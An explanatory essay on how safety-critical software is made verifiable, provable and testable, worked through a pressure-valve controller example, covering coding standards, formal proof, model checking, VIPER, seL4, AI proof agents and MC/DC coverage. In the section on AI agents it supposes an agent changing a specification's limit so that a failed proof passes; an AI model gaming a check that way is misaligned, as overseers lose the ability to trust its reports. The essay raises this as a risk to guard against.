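MISRA C, a set of rules for the C language that began in the British motor industry, often bans a construct outright rather than warning programmers to use it carefully. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing a safe, secure system* compares it with CERT C, another set of rules, on one such construct. The instruction in CERT C is to "be aware" of the side effects, while MISRA C disallows the construct. A tool can check compliance with the MISRA C rule by finding every use of the construct, but it cannot check whether a developer was aware of the side effects.

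The MISRA rule is verifiable by the definition in the last section, but the CERT rule is not, or at least not by a tool. MISRA C also rules out harmless uses, though. The magazine presents CERT C's flexibility as an advantage for projects that apply rules to existing code, where strict bans could force programmers to rewrite large parts of a working program.

SPARK is a subset of Ada designed for proof. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* cites the exclusion of exceptions and aliasing as examples of how SPARK makes the language easier to analyse. Aliasing means that two names refer to the same place in memory. Suppose a routine in the controller receives a pressure p and a command c. It sets c first to 0 and then to 25(p − 6). At 9 bar, c should be 75. But if another part of the program passes the same variable for both, setting c to 0 also sets p to 0, and the formula gives 25(0 − 6) =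 −150. The clamp turns that into 0, so the valve stays shut at 9 bar even though R1 still holds.

Anyone who analysed the routine assuming that p and c were separate would conclude that it worked. According to the Ada guidance, some analysis methods make this assumption, and not all of their tools check it. In SPARK the assumption is part of the language, and the tools reject a call that breaks it.

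If the code has no aliasing, a tool can also determine which inputs affect each output and compare the result with the design. The controller's command should depend only on the pressure readings and the operator's button. If the tool shows that the command also depends on the laptop port, it has found the leftover diagnostic routine from the last section without anyone plugging in a laptop.

Developers can also write requirements in SPARK and prove that the code meets them. Brosgol and Rogers (2019) say in *A Practical Introduction to Formal Development and Verification of High-Assurance Software* that a project can adopt this gradually, through several levels of assurance. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, reports that Lockheed Martin first used SPARK in 1997 for control software on the C-130J transport aircraft, and that BAE Systems later used it to prove critical properties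 of that software during maintenance.

### Whether the rules reduce faults

Programmers can follow all these rules and still write faulty code, and following a rule can even hide a fault. Many coding standards require programmers to give every variable a starting value. Suppose the controller's programmer sets the trip limit to 0 to satisfy this rule, then forgets the line that should set it to 8. The controller will trip at any pressure above zero. A tool could have reported that the program reads a limit nobody has set, but the starting value prevents it from detecting the mistake. The Ada guidance therefore recommends using such a tool rather than requiring a starting value for every variable.

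Several studies have compared violations of MISRA C with real faults. Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the value of coding standards*, used the version history and fault records of an industrial embedded project to examine whether violations and faults rose and fell together, and how often programmers later changed the lines that broke each rule to fix a fault. Only a small minority of the rules located faulty lines significantly better than chance, and the overall correlation between violations and faults was negative. *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, also by Boogerd and Moonen, examined a larger software project and found ten rules that were significant predictors of where faults lay.

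Enforcing the other rules may do harm, because any change to a program can introduce a new fault. A team that rewrites hundreds of harmless lines to satisfy a checker could make the product less reliable. Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Using Software History to Guide Deployment of Coding Standards*, suggest that companies use their own fault records to decide which rules to follow and which violations to fix first.

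These studies are limited because fault records contain only the faults that someone found, and a rule that every programmer followed produces no violations to study. The projects also used the 2004 edition of MISRA C, which MISRA has since replaced. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a low violation count as evidence that a program is correct.

They are much weaker evidence against restrictions whose purpose is to make a check possible. Banning recursive functions makes stack use easier to calculate, whether or not such functions contain more mistakes. A team that bans recursion but never calculates its stack use gains little from the ban, and a study of violations and faults would not show whether the team had done the calculation.

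Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, find that definitive evidence is rare for the techniques that safety standards require or recommend, including coding standards, and that there is little compelling evidence for the standards as a whole. Aviation has an excellent safety record, but the standards may not be the cause, since careful developers might produce safe software and also comply with standards. Graydon and Holloway discuss planting defects in source code and counting how many of them reviewers find. Researchers could use this method to test whether short functions and simple control flow help reviewers as much as the rule writers expect.

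### ISO 26262 and IEC 61508

The main standards for cars and industrial control also require verifiability, but in different places. The table compares the 2011 edition of DO-178C with the second editions of the other two.

| | DO-178C (2011) | ISO 26262 (2018) | IEC 61508 (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, from least to most strict | D to A | A to D | 1 to 4 |
| Requirements | High-level ones verifiable from level C, low-level ones from level B | Safety requirements verifiable at every grade | Software safety requirements verifiable and testable, in proportion to the grade |
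| Source code | Verifiable from level B | Strong recommendation of low complexity and a language subset at every grade | Readable, understandable and testable |
| Recursion | If unbounded, an example of unverifiable architecture | Recommendation to avoid it at A and B, stronger at C and D | Recommendation to limit it at 2, stronger at 3 and 4 |
| Hazard analysis | In a separate process | Part 3 of the standard | Part 1 of the standard |

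Grade D is the strictest in ISO 26262, which covers cars, but in DO-178C, which covers aeroplanes, it is the least strict grade that has any objectives. ISO 26262 is also stricter than DO-178C at the bottom of its scale, where even there a safety requirement like R5 would fail for being unverifiable.

From level C upwards, DO-178C requires developers to write a coding standard for the project and show that the code conforms to it, but it has no list of banned constructs. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 name particular restrictions and specify how strongly they recommend each one. Under IEC 61508, a developer who does not follow a strong recommendation has to record the reason and agree it with the assessor. The pressure controller's programmer could use recursion without explaining why if the controller belonged at grade 1, but would have to justify it at grade 3.

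ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 also cover the hazard analysis that the requirements come from, which DO-178C leaves to other processes. But they do not cover every decision that affects safety. Graydon and Holloway give the example of electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep a skidding car on course. ISO 26262 applies to the design of the system if a manufacturer fits it, but not to the decision whether to do so, which might matter more for safety.

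## Provability: what mathematics can guarantee about a program

Provability is the extent to which mathematics can guarantee that a program has its required properties. A proof about the pressure controller covers every pressure allowed by the proof's assumptions, not only those that someone tested.

Mathematics can prove some of the controller's requirements more fully than others. R1 requires the valve command to stay between 0 and 100 percent, which is a matter of arithmetic, so an engineer can prove whether the code meets it. For R2, an engineer can prove a limit on the number of instructions in each cycle, but needs a model of the processor to convert that limit into milliseconds. For R4, a proof could show that the limit in the code equals 8, but not that anyone approved that value. The three main techniques are deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation.

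### Deductive proof

In a deductive proof, someone states what is true before a piece of code runs and derives what must be true afterwards. The controller calculates its command c in three steps:

1. Set c to 25(p − 6).
2. If c is below 0, set c to 0.
3. If c is above 100, set c to 100.

After step 2, c is at least 0, because either it already was or the program has just set it to 0. Step 3 changes c only if it is above 100, and then sets it to 100. So c ends up between 0 and 100 whatever p was.

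Loops need another method because the controller repeats its cycle forever, and nobody can check every pass individually. The usual solution is an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. For R1, the invariant is that the stored command lies between 0 and 100. The command is 0 at start-up. Each pass either leaves it unchanged or replaces it with the result of the three steps above, so if the invariant holds before a pass, it also holds afterwards. According to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program by this method, long before Floyd published its general form in 1967.

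Engineers now use software to check the steps of a proof. With a proof assistant, a person writes a detailed proof and the assistant checks it. Other tools find most of the proof themselves but need hints, such as loop invariants. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) identifies finding these hints as the main burden of using such tools.

### Model checking

A model checker explores every state that a system can reach. Suppose an engineer wants to confirm that the controller trips only after three consecutive readings above 8 bar. Until it trips, the controller only compares each reading with 8 bar, so the model needs just two kinds of reading, high and low. Each state consists of the controller's count and the last two readings, which the engineer includes so that the checker can check the count against them.

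| Count | Last two readings | If the next is low | If the next is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low, low | Count becomes 0 | Count becomes 1 |
| 1 | low, high | Count becomes 0 | Count becomes 2 |
| 0 | high, low | Count becomes 0 | Count becomes 1 |
| 2 | high, high | Count becomes 0 | Controller trips |

The checker starts in the first row, tries both kinds of reading, adds any new states it reaches, and repeats this until it finds no new states. It finds four states and eight transitions. Only one transition trips the controller, and it occurs when a third high reading follows two others. Trying every combination of sensor values would take about 69 billion runs.

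If the programmer had forgotten to reset the count after a low reading, the checker would report a counterexample, which is a sequence of readings on which the program fails, such as high, low, high, high. The programmer can use it to help locate the error.

Model checking is limited by how fast the number of states can grow. Each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number, so thirty can multiply it by about a billion. Engineers therefore often check a simplified model, which they can do before the code is written. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, used a model checker on the requirements for a small rotorcraft's fail-safe software.

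### Abstract interpretation and false alarms

Abstract interpretation calculates with whole ranges of values at once. Suppose the pressure can be anything from 0 to 12 bar. An analyser works through the controller's calculation as follows:

| Step | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 12 |
| p − 6 | −6 | 6 |
| 25(p − 6) | −150 | 150 |
| After the lower limit | 0 | 150 |
| After the upper limit | 0 | 100 |

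The last row proves R1 for every pressure in the range. If the programmer leaves out the limiter, the analyser's final range is −150 to 150, so it cannot prove R1. The alarm is real here, because a pressure of 12 bar does produce a command of 150 percent.

Some alarms are false. Suppose a program computes x − x, where x is between 0 and 12. The result is always 0. But a simple interval analyser treats the two occurrences of x as if they could differ, so it calculates a range from 0 − 12 to 12 − 0, or −12 to 12. If the result is required to be 0, the analyser will raise an alarm even though the program is correct.

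This analysis is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, but it is not complete, meaning it cannot establish every true property. Soundness or completeness alone does not make a tool useful, since a tool that approves nothing is sound and a tool that approves everything is complete. For safety, engineers usually insist on soundness and accept some false alarms.

A better analyser could detect that both occurrences of x refer to the same value. It would take longer to run, and it would still fail to verify some other correct programs.

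### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

R1 is a property of this kind. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program meets R1. For any program P, we could write a controller that commands 0 percent while it runs P and then commands 150 percent if P finishes. This controller violates R1 exactly when P finishes, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

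So no tool can work automatically on every program, always give an answer, and be both sound and complete. Useful tools are possible if any one of these demands is dropped. The interval analyser gives up completeness, and a proof assistant gives up automation, since a person has to supply the proof and may fail to find one. A model checker can settle every question about a system as small as the trip logic. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and the three-step proof of R1 is as valid as any other mathematical proof.

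A real computer has finite memory, so a tool could in principle explore all its states. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not to their text. A tool can always determine whether a program contains a jump statement, for example, which is part of the appeal of coding rules that ban constructs outright.

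### From "proved" to "safe"

It is tempting to argue that a program is safe because someone has proved it. That argument needs at least four premises:

- The specification is right.
- The mathematical model matches the machine.
- The proof tool is sound.
- The compiler preserves the program's meaning.

C.A.R. Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, wrote that people could rely greatly on a program's results only once they had established the correctness of the program, its compiler and the computer's hardware. Even then, he wrote in the passage, which is reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He did not list the specification or the proof tool, and critics have attacked both.

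### Is the specification right?

A controller that always commanded 0 percent would satisfy R1, so a proof tool would accept it, even though the valve would stay shut until the vessel burst.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that, in principle, no formal proof can cover the step from what people need, which is informal, to the program, which is formal. They added that real specifications are long and peculiar, citing as an extreme case the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They also argued that comparing a program with its specification is valuable only if the two are independent, but developers usually adjust each to fit the other.

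Testing also depends on the informal step, so that step is no reason to prefer testing to proof. A tester who expects a command of 75 percent at 9 bar gets that number from the same requirement. The objection about independence also applies to tests that a programmer writes after looking at the code.

Testing the specification itself can reduce the risk. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked Gerwin Klein what remains to test in seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the processor and memory) with a machine-checked proof. Among other things, the team tests proved code to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

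### Does the model match the machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer rejected this premise in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, but that a running program causes physical events in a computer. People can learn about those events only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

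Ten researchers responded angrily to Fetzer's article in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, complaining that he had misrepresented their goal as an absolute guarantee. The logician Barwise reviewed the dispute in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* and treated program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a model, and they apply to the world to the extent that the model fits it. Barwise thought Fetzer's opponents tended to blur the distinction between model and world when they wrote about computers. But he also thought models of computers are better than most, because people built the computers and know how they work.

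Fetzer seems to be right that nobody can prove a physical valve controller will work tomorrow, but wrong about what follows from that. Engineers calculate a bridge's loads even though nobody can prove that it will stand, and testing cannot provide certainty either. As Paulson puts it, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that proof makes testing unnecessary.

The practical danger is a model that omits something important. Suppose the controller calculates in raw sensor counts, with 256 counts to the bar, and stores them as signed 16-bit integers, which can't exceed 32,767. A pressure of 12 bar reads as 3,072, and 6 bar as 1,536. The program calculates 25 × (3,072 − 1,536) = 38,400, which is too large to store. On many processors the result wraps round to −27,136, which the limiter turns into 0, so the valve closes when it should be fully open. A proof that assumes unbounded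 integers would miss this error, but a tool that models 16-bit integers would catch it.

Barwise was more worried about models of the world outside the computer. Many faults in working programs arise because nobody anticipated a situation or something a user does, and modelling a user's beliefs and abilities is much harder than modelling a processor.

### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical systems. Its designers kept it simple so that people could prove things about it. They described it at four levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates, and wanted to show that each level implemented the one above. Promotional material soon described VIPER as a microprocessor with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms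 to it".

Cohn, who carried out the formal proofs of the VIPER microprocessor at Cambridge, objected in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* to the claim that the chip had been proved correct. NASA commissioned an outside review, and *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) found gaps at several levels.

| Levels compared | Evidence |
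|---|---|
| Effect of each instruction, and the sequence of events that carries it out | A machine-checked proof with over a million steps |
| Effect of each instruction, and a model of the chip's main blocks | A partial proof, without the final comparison |
| Main blocks, and logic gates | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns, but no proof that they covered every case |

Even the finished proof did not show that the arithmetic unit added correctly, because the same unexamined expression stood for the unit at both levels. The top-level specification also left out resets and the time limit for memory to respond, and it did not define signed numbers, although the informal description relied on them.

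In the simulation method, engineers marked some inputs as unknown so that one run could cover many cases. Like the interval analyser with x − x, the method rejected some correct circuits but was supposed never to accept a wrong one. The method couldn't handle the whole 32-bit arithmetic unit, so the designers checked the unit in eight 4-bit slices and combined the results using ordinary engineering arguments.

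Cohn's work found mistakes. In one model, the processor checked whether the previous instruction was legal, instead of checking the one it had just fetched. The chips did not have this fault, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Because the model and the chips differed, a successful proof about the model would have been weak evidence about the chips.

Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER's makers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally, but had not formally verified it. In May 1991, a defence minister acknowledged in Parliament that theoreticians were debating whether VIPER was "proved", but said that nobody had found an error in the design (Hansard, 1991). He said the ministry considered it the best microprocessor available for safety-critical work. The ministry was not using it in any safety-critical system of its own at the time.

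In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) interpreted the controversy as a disagreement about the meaning of "proof". That is part of it. But although the design may have been excellent, the promotional claim fails even under a looser meaning of the word, because nobody had completed the chain of arguments from instructions to gates.

Cohn's remedy was to ban the word "verified" on its own. A claim should state which behaviour the proof covers, how detailed the models are, and what the proof assumes about normal operation. For the controller, "verified" might become "proved to keep its command between 0 and 100 percent, at the level of source code, for pressures from 0 to 12 bar".

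De Millo and colleagues had warned that people who believe a program is proved tend to remove its safeguards, which makes any failure worse. VIPER's designers kept safeguards in place. John Kershaw, who led the project, accepted Fetzer's point about physical devices and wrote that the team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right. Two VIPER chips could run side by side and halt if their results differed. The same reasoning favours keeping the controller's alarm for an out-of-range command, even after someone has proved that the program can never trigger it, because the proof does not cover faults such as a damaged memory cell.

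### Is the proof tool sound?

In their best-known argument, De Millo and colleagues say that mathematicians come to believe a proof by reading it, explaining it to each other and reusing the result, finding mistakes along the way. Even this process can be slow to expose an error, and Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour conjecture survived for eleven years. Program proofs are long and dull, so nobody will read them, and De Millo and colleagues concluded that nobody should believe them. They predicted that an automatic tool would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program of any size.

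That prediction was wrong, as seL4 shows. They were right that nobody wants to read such proofs, but a small program can check millions of dull steps. VIPER shows why this matters. One of its designers had proved by hand that two of the models agreed, but Cohn's machine-checked work later showed that one of the models was faulty.

The checker could also have a bug, and so could the operating system and computer it runs on. Cohn raised this problem and suggested a standard format for proofs, so that people at another site could check them with separate software. Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one, so a second checker takes fairly little work to build. Shankar and colleagues add that many projects share the same tools, and a failure in any of them can expose a false claim of soundness. This premise now seems the least worrying of the four, provided the checker is small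 and widely used.

### Does the compiler preserve meaning?

Most proofs are about source code, but the processor runs the compiler's output. If a faulty compiler dropped the comparison with 100, the proof of R1 would still be valid for the source code, but the controller would send 150 percent at 12 bar.

CompCert is a C compiler whose central theorem is that, if compilation succeeds, the output behaves as the source program specifies, provided the language defines what that program should do. By 2009 the compiler and its proof came to about 42,000 lines, most of them proof, and had taken about three person-years. The stages the theorem did not cover included the assembler and linker, which produce the final executable.

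These boundaries seem to matter in practice. Paulson describes how a study of C compilers found bugs in unverified parts of CompCert, and he takes the evidence to suggest that people do not find bugs in verified code. This is encouraging, but two or three well-known projects are a small sample, and their developers were unusually careful.

The seL4 team's 2009 proof covered about 8,700 lines of C. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. Researchers later compared the compiled kernel with its source code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Klein told Paulson that the team still tests the code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, and timing.

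The original proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools that others could reuse. At 220 working days a year, that is about half a day for each line of C. Few manufacturers would pay for that much work on a valve controller.

### Proofs written by AI agents

In 2026 AI agents began to take over much of this work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand, and reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex get better results than systems built specially for writing proofs. Language models make mistakes, but *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* points out that these mistakes matter little here, because a proof checker rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it.

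Formal proof is being applied to substantial software. According to *Pre-QED* (2026), a project called OSS-Verify targeted 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, produced machine-checked proofs and found hundreds of bugs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a large collection of security software that agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a subset of Ada. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), many Claude Code agents work in parallel on a proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel.

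Cost and time are harder to compare. *SpecAgent* (2026), a system that writes formal specifications for C code and uses a tool to check the code against them, needed an average of about 99 calls to a language model and $0.62 in fees. Its developers contrast the time it takes with five months of manual work on a program that reads security certificates. The tasks differ, so the figures don't give a reliable ratio, and the fee excludes the time people spend deciding whether the specifications are right. Even so, the difference is large enough that the automated method is clearly faster.

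Verifying a whole project is harder than proving a single specification. On *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified code repositories, GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3 percent of the specifications when it wrote both code and proofs. If a repository had 20 specifications and the agent had an independent 87.3 percent chance of satisfying each, it would complete the repository only about 7 percent of the time. The chances are not independent, because many proofs rely on the same intermediate results. *Vero* finds that completing a repository depends mainly on sustained proof work, and that some agents were still writing proofs when their time ran out.

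Elsewhere, the specification has become the main difficulty. *Pre-QED* argues that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. OSS-Verify took its specifications from fuzz harnesses, small programs that testers write to feed a library random inputs. A harness may call the library's functions in only one order, and the theorem then covers only that order. This is like proving R1 for a controller that takes one reading and switches off. *The Prover Is the Judge* similarly concludes from building software that the largest remaining risk was a specification that did not match the published standard it came from. Standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications caught problems that the proofs had missed.

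*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that people stop reviewing the code and concentrate on a formal specification of perhaps 25 lines. This is attractive if the specification is that short, but one for the French railway payroll would be longer.

If an agent can edit the specification, it could respond to a failed proof of R1 by changing the upper limit from 100 to 150, and the checker would accept the result. The xv6 agents do edit specifications, but a proof about the whole kernel has to fit the parts together, so it fails if a wrong specification for one function conflicts with another part. The checker has nothing to compare the top-level specification with, so a person still has to read it.

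## Testability: what running a program can establish

The pressure controller needs testing for R2, the 50 ms limit, because a proof about source code does not show how fast the code runs on a real processor. Engineers use "testable" in three senses: that a requirement has a clear pass mark, that a tester can control a program's inputs and see their effects, or that tests are likely to expose any fault the program contains.

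### Requirements with a pass mark

A requirement is testable if someone can write a test for it and say in advance which results would pass. NASA expects engineers to have acceptance criteria for every requirement before they start verifying a product. R2 has such a criterion, but R5 ("responds quickly") does not.

The tester also needs an oracle, which is whatever supplies the correct answer to compare with the result. For R2, a stopwatch and the number 50 are enough. For the valve command, the oracle might be a second program that calculates 25(p − 6) separately.

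People can't check millions of results themselves, so large sets of tests need automatic oracles. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) point out that these oracles usually check only some of the conditions a correct result must meet. An oracle that checked only whether the command was between 0 and 100 percent would accept a command of 20 percent at 9 bar, where the correct command is 75 percent.

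### Controllability and observability

In *Testability of Software Components*, Freedman (1991) borrowed two ideas from hardware testing. A component is observable if its output depends only on the inputs the tester supplies. It is controllable if the tester can produce every output its specification allows.

The controller is not observable in this sense. A reading of 9 bar gives a command of 0 if it is the first or second high reading in a row, and 75 if it is the third. A tester who didn't know about the count would see the same input give different outputs. The controller has two hidden values, the count and whether it has tripped, and the programmer can fix the problem by making both of them inputs. The tester can then set the count to 2 and supply a single reading. Freedman measures how far a program is from being observable by the number of extra inputs it needs, so the controller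 scores 2.

If the programmer declares the command as a 16-bit integer, the controller is not controllable either, because no input will produce 150. Declaring a range of 0 to 100 makes it controllable. Freedman describes an experiment in which a program took less time to build and test when its specification had both properties.

Engineers often use "controllability" more loosely to mean how easily a tester can put the program into a particular state, and "observability" to mean how easily the tester can see what happens inside it. The alarm after the clamp is a controllability problem in this looser sense, because no pressure can set it off.

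### How faults hide from tests

Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, define testability as the probability that tests will reveal a fault if there is one. A fault causes a failure only if three things happen in order:

1. Execution: an input makes the program run the faulty code.
2. Infection: the faulty code produces a wrong value inside the program.
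3. Propagation: the wrong value affects an output.

Suppose the controller's programmer types 35 instead of 25 in the formula for the command. In each test, the controller starts untripped and the tester holds the pressure at a random value between 0 and 16 bar. The controller uses the formula only after it trips, which happens above 8 bar, so half the tests execute the fault, and all of those produce a wrong value. But from 10 bar upwards the correct formula also gives 100 or more, and the clamp reduces both results to 100. Only a quarter of the tests that execute the fault, those between 8 and 10 bar, reveal it. A random test therefore has a 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/8 chance of revealing the fault, and 35 random tests have a 99 percent chance of finding it.

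Now suppose the formula is right, but the programmer wrote "8 bar or above" instead of "above 8 bar". Every test executes that comparison, but only one of the sensor's 4,096 possible readings, exactly 8 bar, gives a wrong result. The tester would need about 19,000 random tests for the same 99 percent chance of finding the error, but only one test if they deliberately try 8 bar. So testability in this sense depends on both the program and how the inputs are chosen.

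The clamp hides errors because it turns many different values into the same one. Once the controller has tripped, about three quarters of the possible readings lead to a command of exactly 0 or exactly 100. Voas and Miller report that faults seem more likely to escape random testing when there are more possible inputs than possible outputs. They recommend confining operations like this to a few small modules, which people can check by proof or exhaustive testing.

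They also recommend that modules expose more of their internal values, although programmers usually learn to hide them. If the controller reported the command before the clamp as well as after it, the tester would see the mistaken 35 in half the tests instead of an eighth. The clamp makes R1 easy to prove but the formula harder to test, which shows that provability and testability can conflict.

### Estimating testability, and whether to increase it

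Voas's *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric* describes how a tool can estimate the three probabilities. The tool runs the program on random inputs and counts how often each statement executes. It then makes small changes to a statement, such as swapping an operator, and counts how often the program's internal state differs afterwards. Finally, it alters stored values while the program runs and counts how often the output changes. The tool needs no oracle because it compares the altered program with the original, which need not be correct.

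Voas and Miller hoped to use these estimates in a "squeeze play". Programmers would write code that was unlikely to contain faults that rarely cause failures, and testers would then rule out faults that cause them more often. If every possible fault in the controller would show up in at least one test in eight, 35 tests without a failure would give 99 percent confidence that it had none.

Bertolino and Strigini argue that small planted changes may be realistic for a short procedure, but that many failures of large systems come from subtler faults, such as two modules that interpret the same data differently. They also point out that one fault can mask another. The estimates are therefore least reliable for complex programs.

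Bertolino and Strigini's other objection is that a program that readily reveals its faults in tests will also readily fail in service. Any fault that survives in the controller will affect at least one demand in eight. Removing the clamp would make the wrong formula easier to detect, but any fault that testers missed could then send the valve an impossible command. Bertolino and Strigini recommend keeping the program robust and having the oracle monitor the program's internal state. They therefore define testability as the probability that the oracle rejects a test of a faulty program, whether or not the output is wrong. This definition seems better because it gives programmers no reason to make their software fragile.

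### Measuring R2 on the real computer

R2 leaves about 20 ms to compute and send the command in the worst case, when the pressure passes 8 bar just after a reading, and about 30 ms in the best case, when it does so just before one.

Suppose computing and sending take 20.1 ms. The total delay then varies between 40.1 and 50.1 ms, and the controller breaks R2 only when the pressure rises in the first 0.1 ms after a reading, which is 1 percent of the time. An engineer who raises the pressure at 50 random moments has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no violation. With an artificial sensor signal synchronised with the controller's clock, the engineer can simulate a rise just after a reading every time, so the first run will reveal the problem.

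The engineer also has to measure the delay without changing it. Bertolino and Strigini warn that debuggers and tracing tools often insert extra code or interrupt the program. If such a tool added 0.2 ms, a controller that really took 19.9 ms would fail the test. They suggest watching the hardware's signals with a logic analyser, or leaving the monitoring code in the delivered product.

Even a perfect measurement covers only the runs measured. A processor may take longer on another run, for example if it has to fetch data from slower memory. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list post from the timing-analysis company AbsInt, Kästner (2015) accepts that some processor designs make it impossible to guarantee a maximum execution time. Kästner advises choosing a predictable processor and proving a limit, rather than relying on statistics for an unpredictable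 one. AbsInt sells tools for such proofs, but the advice is sound for a controller this simple. Tests on the rig would then check whether the processor model behind the proof was realistic.

### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

Testers rarely know how likely faults are to hide, so they often measure how much of the code their tests have run. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that nobody has managed to define an objective test measure of software quality, which is partly why aviation relies on structural coverage. DO-178C requires more of it at higher assurance levels:

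- Statement coverage, at level C: the tests execute every statement.
- Decision coverage, at level B: the tests also make every decision come out both true and false, and use every entry and exit point.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), at level A: the tests also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway insists that structural coverage analysis is not a form of testing, although people often talk about "MC/DC testing". Developers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and then look for code that the tests did not run. Such a gap may mean that the tests were incomplete, or that the code has no corresponding requirement, like the diagnostic routine that a programmer left in the controller. Tests of R1 to R4 would never run that routine, so the coverage report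 would list its lines as not run.

Suppose a later version of the controller has a manual trip button and a check for a broken sensor. It trips if this decision is true:

sensor valid AND (pressure high OR manual trip)

A single test that trips the controller may be enough to execute every statement. For decision coverage, the tester adds a test in which it does not trip. If nobody presses the button in either test, both could pass even if the programmer had forgotten to connect it. There are eight combinations of the three conditions, and MC/DC needs four of them:

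| Test | Sensor valid | Pressure high | Manual trip | Controller trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the sensor, tests 1 and 3 only in the pressure, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. The outcome changes in each pair, so each condition affects it independently. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough to show this for all ten.

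Aviation adopted MC/DC because it requires fewer tests than exhaustive testing. According to Holloway, the committee behind DO-178B wanted developers to explore the logic of level A software fully but recognised that trying every combination was impractical. It compromised on MC/DC, a hardware-testing technique that three aircraft programmes had already applied to software. For statement coverage at level C, the only official rationale is that the committee "deemed" it satisfactory.

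The four tests can still miss dangerous faults. If the programmer made the controller trip only when exactly one of "pressure high" and "manual trip" was true, all four tests would pass, but the valve would stay shut if an operator pressed the button while the pressure was high.

Or suppose the requirement was that the button should work even when the sensor is broken. The decision above is then wrong, but all four tests still give the expected results. The tester could replace test 2 with one in which the sensor is broken, the pressure is not high and the operator presses the button. The new set also achieves MC/DC, and it exposes the fault. Two sets of tests can therefore have the same size and coverage even though only one exposes the fault.

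### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Developers have complained about the cost of MC/DC for years. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Critics also argue that MC/DC finds nothing that ordinary tests of the software's requirements would miss.

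Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tested about 6,000 lines of C that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a scientific satellite. They first tested the software against its specification and found several errors, including a threshold a thousand times too large. They then measured the coverage of these tests and wrote more to fill the gaps.

Most of the gaps were in error handling. The satellite had two magnetometers, for example, but neither had failed in a test, so the code for switching between them had never fully run. The analysis also found code that could never run, which the developers removed. The additional tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time. They revealed important errors that the first set had missed, including some that tests written to a slightly weaker criterion would not have caught.

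This is good evidence that MC/DC can find real errors, but Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge that it is a single case. The second set of tests had better coverage, but there were also more tests in total, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A team that spent the same time on further tests of the requirements might have found some of the same errors.

In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes separated these effects by generating 31,000 sets of tests for five Java programs and counting how many planted faults each set detected. Among sets of the same size, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the number of faults found, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted it no better. Planted faults may differ from real ones, and these programs were not safety-critical, but the result is consistent with the two sets of four tests for the controller. Coverage is useful for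 finding untested code, but high coverage is weak evidence that the tested code is correct.

### How long a failure-free run must be

Coverage also doesn't measure how often the software will fail. To estimate the failure rate, testers can run the software under realistic conditions and count failures. The inputs that trigger faults arrive unpredictably, so statisticians can treat failures as random events.

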